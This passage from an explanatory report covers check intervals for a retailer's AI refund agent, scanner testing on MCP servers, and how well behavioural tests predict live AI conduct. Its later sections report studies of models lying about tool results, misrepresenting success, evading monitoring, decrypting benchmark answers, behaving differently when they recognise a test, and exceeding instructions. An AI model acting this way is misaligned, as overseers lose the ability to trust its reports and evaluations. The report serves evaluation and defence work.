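
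Most of this improvement depends on having spare sensors. For a single sensor, the same formulas give a fall from about 22 per cent to 16 per cent. The retailer's refund limit is more like the single sensor, because nothing else would stop a large refund.

Even a full test misses some failures. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) has a separate category for failures that only a real demand reveals. Cavalcante, Scarf and Berrade (2019), in *Imperfect inspection of a system with unrevealed failure*, give the example of a flood barrier that rises during a test but might not rise in a real flood, when conditions are different. Similarly, an agent might refuse every large refund that testers request but grant one to a customer who asks in a way the testers didn't try.

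Cavalcante and colleagues also find that replacing equipment on a schedule, regardless of test results, partly makes up for poor inspection. The retailer could reinstall the approved permissions every night without first checking whether they had changed. This would remove faults that its check had missed, but it could also undo an emergency repair.

### An 89-day study of tool descriptions

Bharti tested the constant-rate model on the published entries for agents' tools in the official MCP registry, using 120 reconstructed snapshots from 30 April to 28 July 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers over that period. For each server, Bharti stored one hash of the whole entry and another of its description.

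On a typical day, 1.47 per cent of entries changed. The constant-rate model turns that figure into the predictions in the second column.

| Days since the snapshot | Entries changed, predicted | Entries changed, measured | Descriptions changed, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35.8% | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 | 58.7% | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 | 73.1% | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The prediction is three times too high after 30 days and almost four times too high after 89, because the same servers changed repeatedly. Three-quarters of the servers never changed during the study, while the 5 per cent that changed most often accounted for 61 per cent of all changes. The 89-day figures are the least certain, since only the servers listed near the start could be followed for that long.

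New servers changed most. Their rate of change in the first week was roughly three to five and a half times the rate in the tenth week. By the square-root formula, the retailer should check a newly listed server about twice as often as an established one.

When the budget for rechecks is limited, prioritising the servers that changed most in the past works better than choosing at random, but it still misses most later changes. Bharti ranked servers by their changes during the first 44 or 60 days and counted how many later changes a recheck of the top 5 per cent would catch. Among servers already listed, it would catch 26 to 29 per cent of those whose entries changed, five to six times as many as a random selection. For changes to descriptions, which matter most to a scanner that judges descriptions, the share was only 19 to 22 per cent, and it fell to between 9 and 12 per cent when servers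 that joined after the ranking were included.

Past changes helped to predict future ones. A server whose description had changed in the first half of the study had a 13.8 per cent chance of another change in the second half, compared with 2.8 per cent for other servers. However, only about one server in 20 had a recorded change at the time of the ranking. The ranking provided no information about the rest, and about half of description changes were on newly added servers.

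Cho and Garcia-Molina had already found a theoretical objection to favouring the most changeable items. If an operator wants as many stored pages as possible to be up to date, checking all pages equally often always works better than checking each in proportion to its rate of change, because a page that changes nine times a day is soon out of date again after a check. In one of their examples, the best plan never checks the most changeable of five pages. If the aim is instead to limit how long pages stay out of date, the same page gets slightly more checks than the others. The retailer couldn't leave a refund tool unchecked, but it could keep the tool at a fixed version or stop using it.

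Bharti's alternative combines content binding with periodic sweeps. Content binding ties each verdict to the exact text that was judged, so when the published text changes, the verdict lapses and the scanner judges the new text. In the last month of the study, this would have required about 39 new judgements a day. A sweep re-examines the whole registry at fixed intervals, so it also covers newly added servers. For 19,000 servers, a weekly sweep takes about 2,700 judgements a day and a monthly one about 630. Search engines have a similar choice between revisiting pages on a schedule and relying on the notices that websites can send when their pages change. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) treats such notices as useful but unreliable, so they can replace only some of the scheduled visits.

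Results from Bharti's scanner suggest that expiry dates are a poor substitute for content binding. Of its 18,543 verdicts, 747 referred to descriptions that were no longer published, and only 13 of those 747 verdicts had passed their expiry date. About half of the 747 were out of date from the start because the scanner had been reading an old copy of the registry. More frequent checks of the same old copy would have produced more wrong verdicts. The scanner is a commercial product and Bharti has not released the verdicts, so outsiders can't confirm these numbers, but the registry data behind the main recommendation are public.

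Like Kraishan's census, the study covers registry entries, not the tool definitions that an agent receives. The retailer should therefore bind its approvals to those definitions, but Bharti's rates don't show how often the definitions would change.

### An interviewing agent whose quality moved in steps

Few studies estimate how long a behavioural assessment of a live AI agent stays useful. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) examines Zara, an agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment company micro1. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews on nine subjects, such as interruptions, delays and coherence. The recordings came in 14 batches, about two weeks apart.

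The agent improved by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), so old evidence would have understated its performance. Much of this change happened when the company had released no new software. Zhang and Esposito calculated that after about five weeks without a new batch, the company could no longer tell whether a change as large as the one from its biggest release had occurred. The 95 per cent confidence interval is one to 21 weeks, so five weeks is an imprecise estimate even for this agent.

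The agent's quality also changed in a few steps rather than steadily. The largest came in late May, seven weeks after the previous release, and nothing in the change log explained it. Someone may have made an unrecorded change, the supplier may have updated the model under the same name, or the mix of candidates may have shifted. When Zhang and Esposito set aside this step and the three releases, they found no clear drift in the overall score. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) also describes evidence about AI systems as often decaying in jumps. An operator can schedule a new assessment after every release but needs regular checks to find a step that nobody recorded.

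Frequent assessments are of little use if the assessors change and nobody corrects for it. A reviewer who joined in May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than a colleague did, so the uncorrected average stayed flat even though the agent improved. Zhang and Esposito recommend having two reviewers score part of every batch.

Zhang and Esposito also found a fault that the nine scores would not have revealed, however often they were measured. In a test version of the agent, a reviewer's overall rating fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9, while the nine scores barely changed. They did not calculate the best interval for the company because they knew neither the cost of a batch nor the harm done by a bad interview. Most operators of AI agents probably don't know these two figures either.

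### The intervals that rules set

Current rules differ widely in how often they require checks. The last column gives half of each interval, which is the average time between a new fault appearing and the next check.

| Rule | Interval | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP 20x, machine checks | 3 days (Class C) or 7 days (Class B) | 1.5 or 3.5 days |
| FedRAMP 20x, staff procedures and other resources | 3 months | 6–7 weeks |
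| FedRAMP 20x, independent assessment | 1 year | 6 months |
| FedRAMP Rev5, outside examination of controls | 1 year for some, up to 3 years for others | 6 to 18 months |
| Payment card standard, network scans | 3 months | 6–7 weeks |
| Payment card standard, assessment of large merchants | 1 year | 6 months |
| Illinois audit law, from 2028 | 1 year | 6 months |
| Anthropic's voluntary policy, risk reports | 3 to 6 months | 6 weeks to 3 months |
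| EU AI Act, conformity assessment | After a substantial modification | Depends on whether someone recognises the change |

An automated check of settings every three days and a yearly assessment look for different faults, so the shorter interval isn't necessarily stricter. If both could find the same fault, the square-root formula would justify FedRAMP's two intervals only if the yearly assessment cost about 15,000 times as much as one automated check. In setting an interval, Brundage and colleagues would consider the risk, the uncertainty and the level of assurance the audit should provide, as well as the speed of change.

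Aviation has a stricter default. Under DO-330, a standard for the software tools that aircraft developers use, an approval lapses unless the applicant can show that it is still valid, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). The paper proposes that every AI governance document state which events end its validity, how long it lasts if none of them occurs, and who must start the renewal. It found no current document that does all this. Srivastava similarly proposes that an assessor review test evidence after a set period or when something the evidence depends on changes, whichever comes first.

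### A possible timetable for the retailer's agent

The following timetable is an inference from the formulas and studies above, and nobody has tested it.

| Part of the deployment | When to check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tool permissions and the €100 limit | Daily | A program can compare them with the baseline at almost no cost |
| Suppliers' tool definitions, and answers to test requests | Daily, using a separate copy for tools that write data | Suppliers may change them without notice |
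| New tools, new write access and new model versions | Before release | The retailer knows about these changes in advance |
| Newly published flaws in the agent's software | On the day of publication | The configuration may not have changed at all |
| A sample of real conversations, partly scored by two people | Every two to four weeks | Quality can change without any recorded cause |
| Dangerous combinations of tools, the work of the people who approve refunds, and the daily checks themselves | Yearly, and after a large change | They need human judgement, and the daily checks can't find these faults |

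The retailer should shorten the yearly interval if its agent gains the power to do much more harm, for example by paying suppliers as well as refunding customers. It should also record how many faults each check finds, so that it can replace the assumed drift rate with an estimate from its own data. Four faults in a year would be consistent with a true rate of about one to ten a year. The best interval would vary only about threefold across that range, because it depends on the square root of the drift rate.

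## How configuration scanners are tested against live systems

If the retailer's nightly scan finds nothing wrong with its 20 tools, either the tools are in order or the scanner cannot detect their faults. A live system has no list of known faults to check the report against, so the report looks the same in both cases. The value of a clean report depends on the scanner's detection rate, its false-alarm rate (the share of sound items it flags), and its coverage (the share of the system it examines).

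Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent has a fault on a given night. If a scanner with full coverage, few false alarms and a 95 per cent detection rate finds no fault, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent. If the detection rate is 50 per cent, it falls only to about 5 per cent.

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a scanner that flags everything catches every attack. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested two ready-made security tools on recorded sessions of AI agents, some of them under attack. A Cisco scanner that reads the list of tools a server offers caught 15.9 per cent of the cases of server tampering but also flagged 16.3 per cent of the harmless cases, so a clean report gave almost no evidence that the server was intact. The other tool, which applies rules to the computer's activity while the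 agent runs, caught every attack but also raised an alarm in every harmless session. Its default rules were written for ordinary servers, and the agent's normal behaviour triggered them.

### Sixty-two planted changes

A tester can plant faults and count how many the scanner finds. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, did this with tfdrift, a free program that ranks changes to cloud settings by severity so that engineers can ignore the trivial ones. It finds the changes using Terraform, a popular infrastructure-as-code tool. The test account, on Amazon's cloud, had 847 resources in more than 150 workspaces, which are groups of settings that Terraform manages together. Of the 62 planted changes, 8 affected security, 11 affected operations, 9 altered labels or descriptions, and 34 were automatic adjustments to the number of servers.

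Terraform's own command listed all 62 changes. When set to show only the top two of its four severity levels, tfdrift listed 17, including seven of the eight security changes. It ranked the eighth, a change to the software version that runs a small cloud program, too low to appear. The paper gives the detection rate as 94 per cent, but seven out of eight is 87.5 per cent. With only eight security changes, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 99.7 per cent, and Bhagvanthakur also warns against relying on the figure. To be 95 per cent confident that a scanner finds at least 95 per cent of such faults, a tester would have to plant 59, and the scanner would have to find them all.

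Ten of the 54 other changes also stayed on the list, a false-alarm rate of 19 per cent. An additional list of expected changes to ignore reduced the false alarms to five, or 9 per cent. Some of these were probably operational changes that an engineer would want to see anyway.

The test measures only how well tfdrift filters what Terraform has already found. If an engineer created a server by hand and never added it to the Terraform files, Terraform would not list it, so tfdrift could not rank it.

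Poor coverage was a larger problem than the filter. At first, tfdrift could not scan 80 per cent of the workspaces because it ran without the files that hold their variable values. Once it looked for these files automatically, it could scan 85 per cent. If security faults were spread evenly across the workspaces, detecting 87.5 per cent of those in the scanned workspaces would mean detecting about 18 per cent of all faults in the account before this change and 74 per cent after it. A summary that said "no critical changes found" could be accurate in both cases. Operators should therefore check how many items a scanner examined and compare this with a count from another source, such as the cloud provider's bill.

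### Checking a sample by hand

Planted faults may differ from real ones, so some researchers instead check a sample of a scanner's results by hand. Kraishan did this in the September 2026 census of MCP servers. The scanner searched 248,817 source files for 31 text patterns and produced 4,719 findings. One person then examined 294 findings, 42 from each of seven types of fault, and 120 files where the scanner had found nothing. Written rules defined each type, and undecidable cases counted as false alarms.

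Overall, 56 per cent of the sampled findings were real. This share, called precision, varied greatly by type. It was 93 per cent for software dependencies without a fixed version, which pattern matching can detect from a single line. It was 17 per cent for command injection, where an outsider's text can run as a command, because pattern matching cannot easily trace where the text ends up.

Kraishan corrects each type's prevalence with a simple formula:

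corrected prevalence = observed prevalence × precision

The scanner flagged command injection in 1.06 per cent of servers, but correcting for false alarms lowers this to 0.18 per cent. The share of servers that accept connections without authentication falls less sharply, from 9.57 to 6.83 per cent. The correction does not account for faults the scanner missed, so Kraishan treats the corrected figures as lower bounds.

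Missed faults are much harder to estimate. Two of the 120 unflagged files checked contained a real fault, a rate of 1.7 per cent. If those files were typical, about 4,100 of the roughly 245,000 unflagged files would contain a missed fault. At a precision of 56 per cent, the scanner found about 2,600 real faults, so its detection rate would be only about 39 per cent. Because this estimate rests on two files, the range is wide, from roughly 15 to 70 per cent.

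The paper also gives a detection rate of 94 to 100 per cent for each type, but only within the labelled sample. That sample includes 42 findings of each type but only a tiny fraction of the unflagged files, so missed faults had little chance of appearing in it. Kraishan acknowledges that the rate for the whole population can't be calculated from these data.

The scanner found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, so there were no findings of that type to check by hand. The servers may have been clean, or the scanner's patterns may have missed the instructions. A tester could learn more by planting a few dozen descriptions that contain hidden instructions, worded in different ways. The scan also left out a third of the registry's servers, mostly because their code was unavailable, and Kraishan excluded these from the percentages instead of counting them as clean.

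### Several scanners on the same servers

Testers can estimate how many faults two scanners both missed if the scanners work independently. If scanner B finds 50 real faults and scanner A finds 40 of them, A's detection rate is probably about 80 per cent. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by catching, marking and recatching some of them.

Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, provide the counts needed for such an estimate. They ran their own scanner, SCAN-MCP, and four others on the same 100 MCP servers, then tried to reproduce each reported fault in an isolated test environment. SCAN-MCP reported 130 faults in single tools, and they confirmed 105 of them. The table applies the fish-counting method to three of the other scanners. The last column is calculated from their counts and does not appear in the paper.

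| Other scanner | Faults reported | Faults confirmed | Confirmed faults that SCAN-MCP also found | Implied detection rate of SCAN-MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, which applies fixed rules | 141 | 27 | 22 | 81% |
| A.I.G, Tencent's AI-based scanner | 191 | 70 | 27 | 39% |
| An AI model given the raw code | 118 | 58 | 14 | 24% |

The three estimates disagree because the scanners are not independent. Semgrep looks for well-known dangerous functions, which SCAN-MCP also finds easily, so the comparison with Semgrep probably makes SCAN-MCP look too good. Scanners that search for different kinds of fault overlap less, so comparing SCAN-MCP with them makes it look worse than it is. The AI model found 44 confirmed faults that SCAN-MCP missed, so the servers had at least 149. SCAN-MCP therefore found at most 70 per cent of them, whether or not the scanners are independent.

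The fifth scanner, from Cisco, made two reports, and both were wrong. Zha and colleagues ran it in a mode that checks whether a tool's code matches its description, so it was mostly looking for a different kind of problem.

Zha and colleagues also tested how SCAN-MCP's filters, which reduce false alarms, affect the number of real faults it finds. With the filters off, SCAN-MCP made 519 reports instead of 150, counting both single tools and combinations, and the number of confirmed faults rose from 124 to 168. The filters therefore spared analysts 369 reports but hid 44 real faults. Whether they are worth using depends on how much time the analysts have and how much damage a missed fault could do.

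SCAN-MCP also looks for dangerous combinations of tools. In one example, a tool that runs commands rejects dangerous ones, but an attacker can use a second tool to write a forbidden command into a file and then ask the first tool to run the file. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 of the 20 combinations that SCAN-MCP reported, and none of the 19 worked with the final tool alone. However, SCAN-MCP checks combinations only within one server, so it would not check the retailer's address tool and replacement-parcel tool together if different suppliers provided them.

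Developers often run the comparisons in which their own scanner wins. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) compared its scanner with two others on one set of servers with labelled faults and another with no known faults of the relevant type. VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms on the second set. That is a good result, but those servers may have faults that earlier checks missed, and a scanner that found one would be marked down for a false alarm.

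### Agreement and disagreement

Scanners for agent skills rarely flag the same skills. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), 82 per cent of the flagged skills were flagged by only one of three scanners.

Much of this disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things. In the ClawHub data, VirusTotal, which specialises in malicious software, flagged 73 per cent of the skills that the marketplace had judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 7 per cent. But SkillSpector flagged 75 per cent of the skills judged merely suspicious. If a marketplace blocked a skill only when two scanners agreed, it would miss most of the skills that each scanner is good at detecting.

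Agreement among scanners that a skill is safe is also weaker evidence than it appears, because scanners with similar methods can miss the same threats (*Skill or Threat?*, 2026). *After the Party* checked 276 cases against a reference standard and estimated that 24 per cent of the cases no scanner had flagged should have been flagged. This estimate applies only to those 276 cases. Researchers also lack an agreed collection of malicious skills to test against, so *Context Matters* (2026) treats scanner results as alerts rather than proof.

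### Learning from later incidents

An operator can also check, after something goes wrong, whether the scanner had given a warning. The email package that began copying its users' messages in September 2025 would make a good test. A tester could run the harmful release through a scanner version that predates the discovery of the copying, because the scanner's developer may have added a rule for that package to later versions.

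Incidents reveal missed faults that no tester would have thought to plant. But they can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because faults that nobody exploits or notices aren't counted. Later events can also support a finding. Zha and colleagues reported that an attacker could combine a browser tool's functions to steal a file from the user's computer. The tool's maintainers at first considered this outside their security responsibilities, but released a fix about two weeks later.

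### When the scanner's own tools are wrong

A scanner can also fail because it receives wrong information. If the retailer's scanner requests a list of permissions and gets an empty list, it may report that no permission is excessive. RIVA, the drift-detection system from Abuzakuk and colleagues, is meant to prevent this by checking each setting in more than one way. For example, it might read a program's logs through the usual tool and then directly from the machine. One AI agent chooses and runs the checks, and another interprets the results. The second agent can reach a conclusion only after a required number of different checks, normally two.

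Abuzakuk and colleagues tested RIVA on simulated cloud failures. The agents had to detect a failure, locate it or explain it. In some runs, one of the tools returned empty text without an error message. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed correctly.

| System | All tools working | Log tool broken | Metrics tool broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single AI agent | 28% | 26% | 29% |
| RIVA, one check required | 28% | 25% | 29% |
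| RIVA, two checks required | 44% | 47% | 53% |
| RIVA, three checks required | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a broken tool, RIVA averaged 50 per cent and the single agent 27 per cent. The single agent did almost as badly when every tool worked, so the broken tools were not the main cause of this gap. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of RIVA's advantage with working tools to dividing the job between two agents. But when only one check was required, the two agents did no better than the single one, so the second check seems to have mattered more than the division of the job.

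The zeros occurred because the test environment did not offer three different ways to check the same thing, so RIVA kept searching until it ran out of steps. A better design would report that it had completed only two checks and lower its confidence. The tests used an open AI model from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. Empty text is also fairly easy to recognise as an error, whereas outdated output, such as last month's permissions, would be harder to catch.

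### The payment-card industry's laboratory test

Companies that must meet the payment-card standard's scanning rule need a passing scan of their internet-facing systems from an Approved Scanning Vendor at least every three months, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *ASV Resource Guide* (2024). The Council, which maintains the standard, approves a vendor only after a laboratory test and repeats the test every year.

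The PCI Security Standards Council's *Become an ASV* describes how the Council tests scanning vendors. The laboratory runs a network that resembles a typical customer's and contains deliberate weaknesses and wrong settings. Before the scan, a Council representative plays a customer on the telephone to test whether the vendor can work out which systems to include. The vendor then scans the network from outside and submits the same kinds of report a customer would receive. The Council judges the reports as well as the scan, because finding a fault doesn't help a customer if the report omits it.

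The PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualification Requirements for Approved Scanning Vendors* (2017), since updated, requires vendors to tell the Council about any material change to their scanners, and the Council may demand a new test within a month. The yearly test also covers recently published flaws. If a vendor has not passed within 30 days of its yearly deadline, its entry on the public list turns red, and after 90 days the Council removes it. Until then, the vendor may normally continue to scan, so a customer on a quarterly schedule could receive about one scan from a vendor that had failed its test.

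This arrangement improves on the research on agent scanners because an independent laboratory knows the right answers and the vendor doesn't choose the test. However, the results are confidential, so a customer learns that a vendor passed but not how many faults its scanner missed. Vendors also know when the test takes place and can assign their best staff to it. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Approved Scanning Vendors* says that approval shows only that a vendor met the Council's requirements and is not an endorsement.

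### Why a laboratory pass may not carry over

A scanner's overall detection rate depends on the mix of faults in the system it scans. For example, a scanner might find 95 per cent of wrong permissions but only 20 per cent of faults in suppliers' programs. In a laboratory where 80 per cent of the faults are wrong permissions and the rest are in suppliers' programs, it would find 80 per cent of all faults. On a live system where only 40 per cent are wrong permissions, the same scanner would find 50 per cent.

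The live system may also block the scanner or contain tools missing from the inventory, and the scanner's credential may open only some of the accounts. The system can change before anyone checks the results. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security scan of 640 MCP servers on the public internet, reports turnover of 41.6 per cent in three days and notes that some of the servers may no longer exist. The scanner's developers are still measuring its precision and detection rate on a labelled test set.

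### Planting faults in production

Planting a fault in the live system tests the scanner's access, its list of tools, the alert and the person who should respond. FedRAMP requires assessors to examine a company's checks, and a planted fault would give them direct evidence of whether those checks work. The retailer could register a harmless extra tool and give it write access to a dummy customer record. If nobody responds by the next morning, the retailer knows that at least one of these parts has failed.

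Planting one such fault a week would give the retailer 52 results a year. If the scanner found all 52, the retailer could be 95 per cent confident that the scanner finds at least 94 per cent of similar faults. The planted faults would have to vary, because 52 copies of the same wrong permission would mostly repeat one test. The retailer would also learn little about false alarms from planted faults, so someone would still have to review a sample of ordinary alerts.

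A planted fault is a real fault until someone removes it. An attacker might find it, or the engineer who planted it might change jobs and forget about it. The agent might use the extra tool while serving a customer. Staff who receive a test alert every week may start to assume that real alerts are tests too.

The retailer can limit these risks by using dummy records and credentials that expire within a day, and by having a second person list every planted fault and confirm that each one is removed. It should never open the real customer database or lift the real refund limit for a test. Because it can't safely plant the most dangerous faults in production, these tests leave a gap in the evidence. To test those faults, it would need a separate copy of the system with the same scanner, the same kinds of credential and invented customers.

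## How well behavioural tests predict a live AI system

A wrong permission is either present or absent, so a tester can plant one and see whether a scanner finds it. Conduct is harder to check, because a behavioural test grades what the retailer's agent does in only some conversations, and the retailer wants to know what it will do in all the others.

Psychologists have long faced this problem with intelligence tests and job interviews, and they distinguish two kinds of validity. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. It has predictive validity if its scores predict later outcomes, in this case how often a behaviour occurs in live use.

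BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, shows how construct validity can fail. It is supposed to measure skill at searching, but Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, which takes a different skill. The safety report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for writing software, contains a simpler example. It includes tests of harmful replies in ordinary conversation, but OpenAI doubts that they reflect the risks of a model that nobody will use as a general chatbot.

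Behavioural tests can fail to predict how a live system behaves, sometimes by design. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks consist of real conversations in which earlier models did badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content in 6.7 per cent of its replies to these prompts but in only about 0.11 per cent of live replies. The gap matters because the two rates do not always rise and fall together. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that four successive models produced no failures on the prompts about extremism, while their live failure rates were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies.

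### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, use an ordinary sample of traffic instead of difficult prompts. Their method, deployment simulation, grew out of the "production evaluations" that OpenAI described in December 2025. It has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
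2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have an AI grader count each known kind. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same grader on live conversations and compare.

The most careful trial covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and compared their forecast rates with the rates in about 700,000 live conversations from March 2026. The table gives the rates for seven of the 20, in cases per 100,000 replies.

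| Misbehaviour | Live rate, previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Live rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
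| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was most accurate for lying about tools (first row), which roughly tripled, almost exactly as predicted. It was least accurate for calculator hacking (last row), in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behaviour was 21 times too low.

Forecasts for GPT-5.4 and two earlier models were generally within a factor of two to five of the live rate of misbehaviour. They were better at predicting whether the rate would rise or fall. For the kinds of misbehaviour that the hard prompts also cover, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the hard prompts correctly predicted seven, about as many as guessing would.

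There was less support for the team's main preregistered hypothesis, that the simulation would predict rates of misbehaviour better than assuming that every rate stayed the same as under the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not overall. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 cases in which the rate changed substantially, but nobody knows before a release which cases those will be.

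The evidence is also a little weaker because Williams and colleagues improved the simulation and revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before anyone on the team had looked at the live results. They later corrected two errors, both of which had favoured their method. After the corrections, the simulation beat the hard prompts by a margin that chance would produce about one time in 20, and they don't treat this as confirmation. They published the results from all three stages, which show that the original forecasts did not convincingly beat either alternative.

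The researchers also traced where the errors came from. To isolate faults in the simulator, they had GPT-5.4 continue its own live conversations in the simulator and compared the resulting rate with its live rate. To isolate changes in what users asked, they compared its replies to old and new conversations inside the simulator. The largest errors came mostly from the simulator. If it had reproduced live conditions perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a simulator more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the models in the study were fairly similar, and a new one with very different abilities might attract different requests.

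The sample also leaves out ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files, and all traffic through OpenAI's API. The retailer rents its model through an API of this kind, so it would have to replay its own customers' conversations.

### Agents that act through tools

Conversations with an agent are also hard to replay because the agent uses tools. If the retailer replayed last month's refund requests with the live refund tool connected, the agent would pay out real money. If the retailer disconnected the tool, the agent would receive an error message that it would rarely see in real use.

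Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitating model could use the tools' outputs from the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past answers from similar tool calls, and read-only versions of network services. An AI judge then compared one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitating model lacked these aids and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had them. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

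OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a forecast based on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, Sol. Because both models were tested in the simulator, the results would have to be compared with live use to show how well they predict Astra's conduct.

Outsiders rarely have access to a developer's conversations with users. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats that users volunteered in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95 per cent were within a factor of 11, which is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones. However, the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour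 closest to agents' work than for the rest, so old chats are a poor basis for predicting how a refund agent will behave.

Researchers can sometimes measure live conduct directly. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 per cent of them and evaded monitoring in about 2 per cent. These rates are per session, while OpenAI's much lower rates are per reply. If one reply in 5,000 is bad, about 2 per cent of 100-reply sessions will contain a bad reply. A forecast per reply therefore can't be compared with a live rate per session.

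### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and most traditional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the records in every group of traditional tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The format, such as an exam-style question, often made the test recognisable.

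A model may be able to recognise a test without thinking about it during the test. In 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples from tests of whether it would deceive or cheat, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 0.018 per cent of live conversations. In simulated deployments, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the live rates on all three measures used.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an OpenAI training run in which a model's recognition that it was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent between an early and a late version. Anthropic now also looks for signs of this recognition inside the model. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), these signs were linked to a choice the model made in 43 per cent of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema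 complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether those choices made the results look better or worse.

A model may behave better when it knows that it is being watched. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but the older Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57 to 53 per cent. Peralice calls the comparison very tentative because it used a single task and the work took a couple of days.

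In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in tests than in comparable live situations. The tests used long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose or a false one changed its score substantially, in opposite directions.

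The two findings may be compatible. The sentence that peralice added described the benchmark as a measure of behaviour, which is a strong hint about its purpose. Without such a hint, an agent might take a blocked refund for a test of persistence and look for a way around the block, even though it would have stopped with a real customer. If this is right, the retailer has to measure the gap between test and live behaviour before correcting a test score, because it can't assume that agents always behave better in tests.

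A model can also mistake a real environment for a test. The news site Transformer reports that the UK AI Security Institute warned of earlier security incidents in which models from companies other than OpenAI exceeded their instructions after wrongly stating that parts of their environment were simulated. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent that misbehaves in an obvious simulation would be careful in a real environment.

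### AI graders and human labels

People cannot read 700,000 conversations, so AI models grade most large tests. Small grading errors matter a great deal when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 20 replies in 100,000 are bad, and the grader catches 80 per cent of them but also flags 0.02 per cent of the good ones. It will flag about 36 replies, 16 correctly and about 20 wrongly. If an update then halves the number of bad replies, the number flagged will fall by only about 22 per cent, to about 28.

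Testers usually check the grader by having people label some of the same replies and seeing how often the grader agrees. Overall agreement is a poor measure for rare behaviour, because a grader that never flagged anything would agree with perfect human labels on 99.98 per cent of the replies in this example. Testers should instead report the share of flagged replies that people also consider bad and the share of unflagged replies that people would have flagged.

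Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier safety reports, but they don't report how accurate those graders were. Their comparison of forecasts with live rates doesn't show this either, because the same grader produced both. If it missed half of all lies about tools both before and after the release, the forecast could still match the measured live rate exactly.

To test whether the choice of grader matters, Sheahan and Carroll had one OpenAI model rank 15 models from four companies by how often they misbehaved, then repeated the ranking with an older OpenAI model, o3. Only five of the 105 pairs of models changed order. But two graders from the same company may make the same mistakes, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that their graders may favour OpenAI's models.

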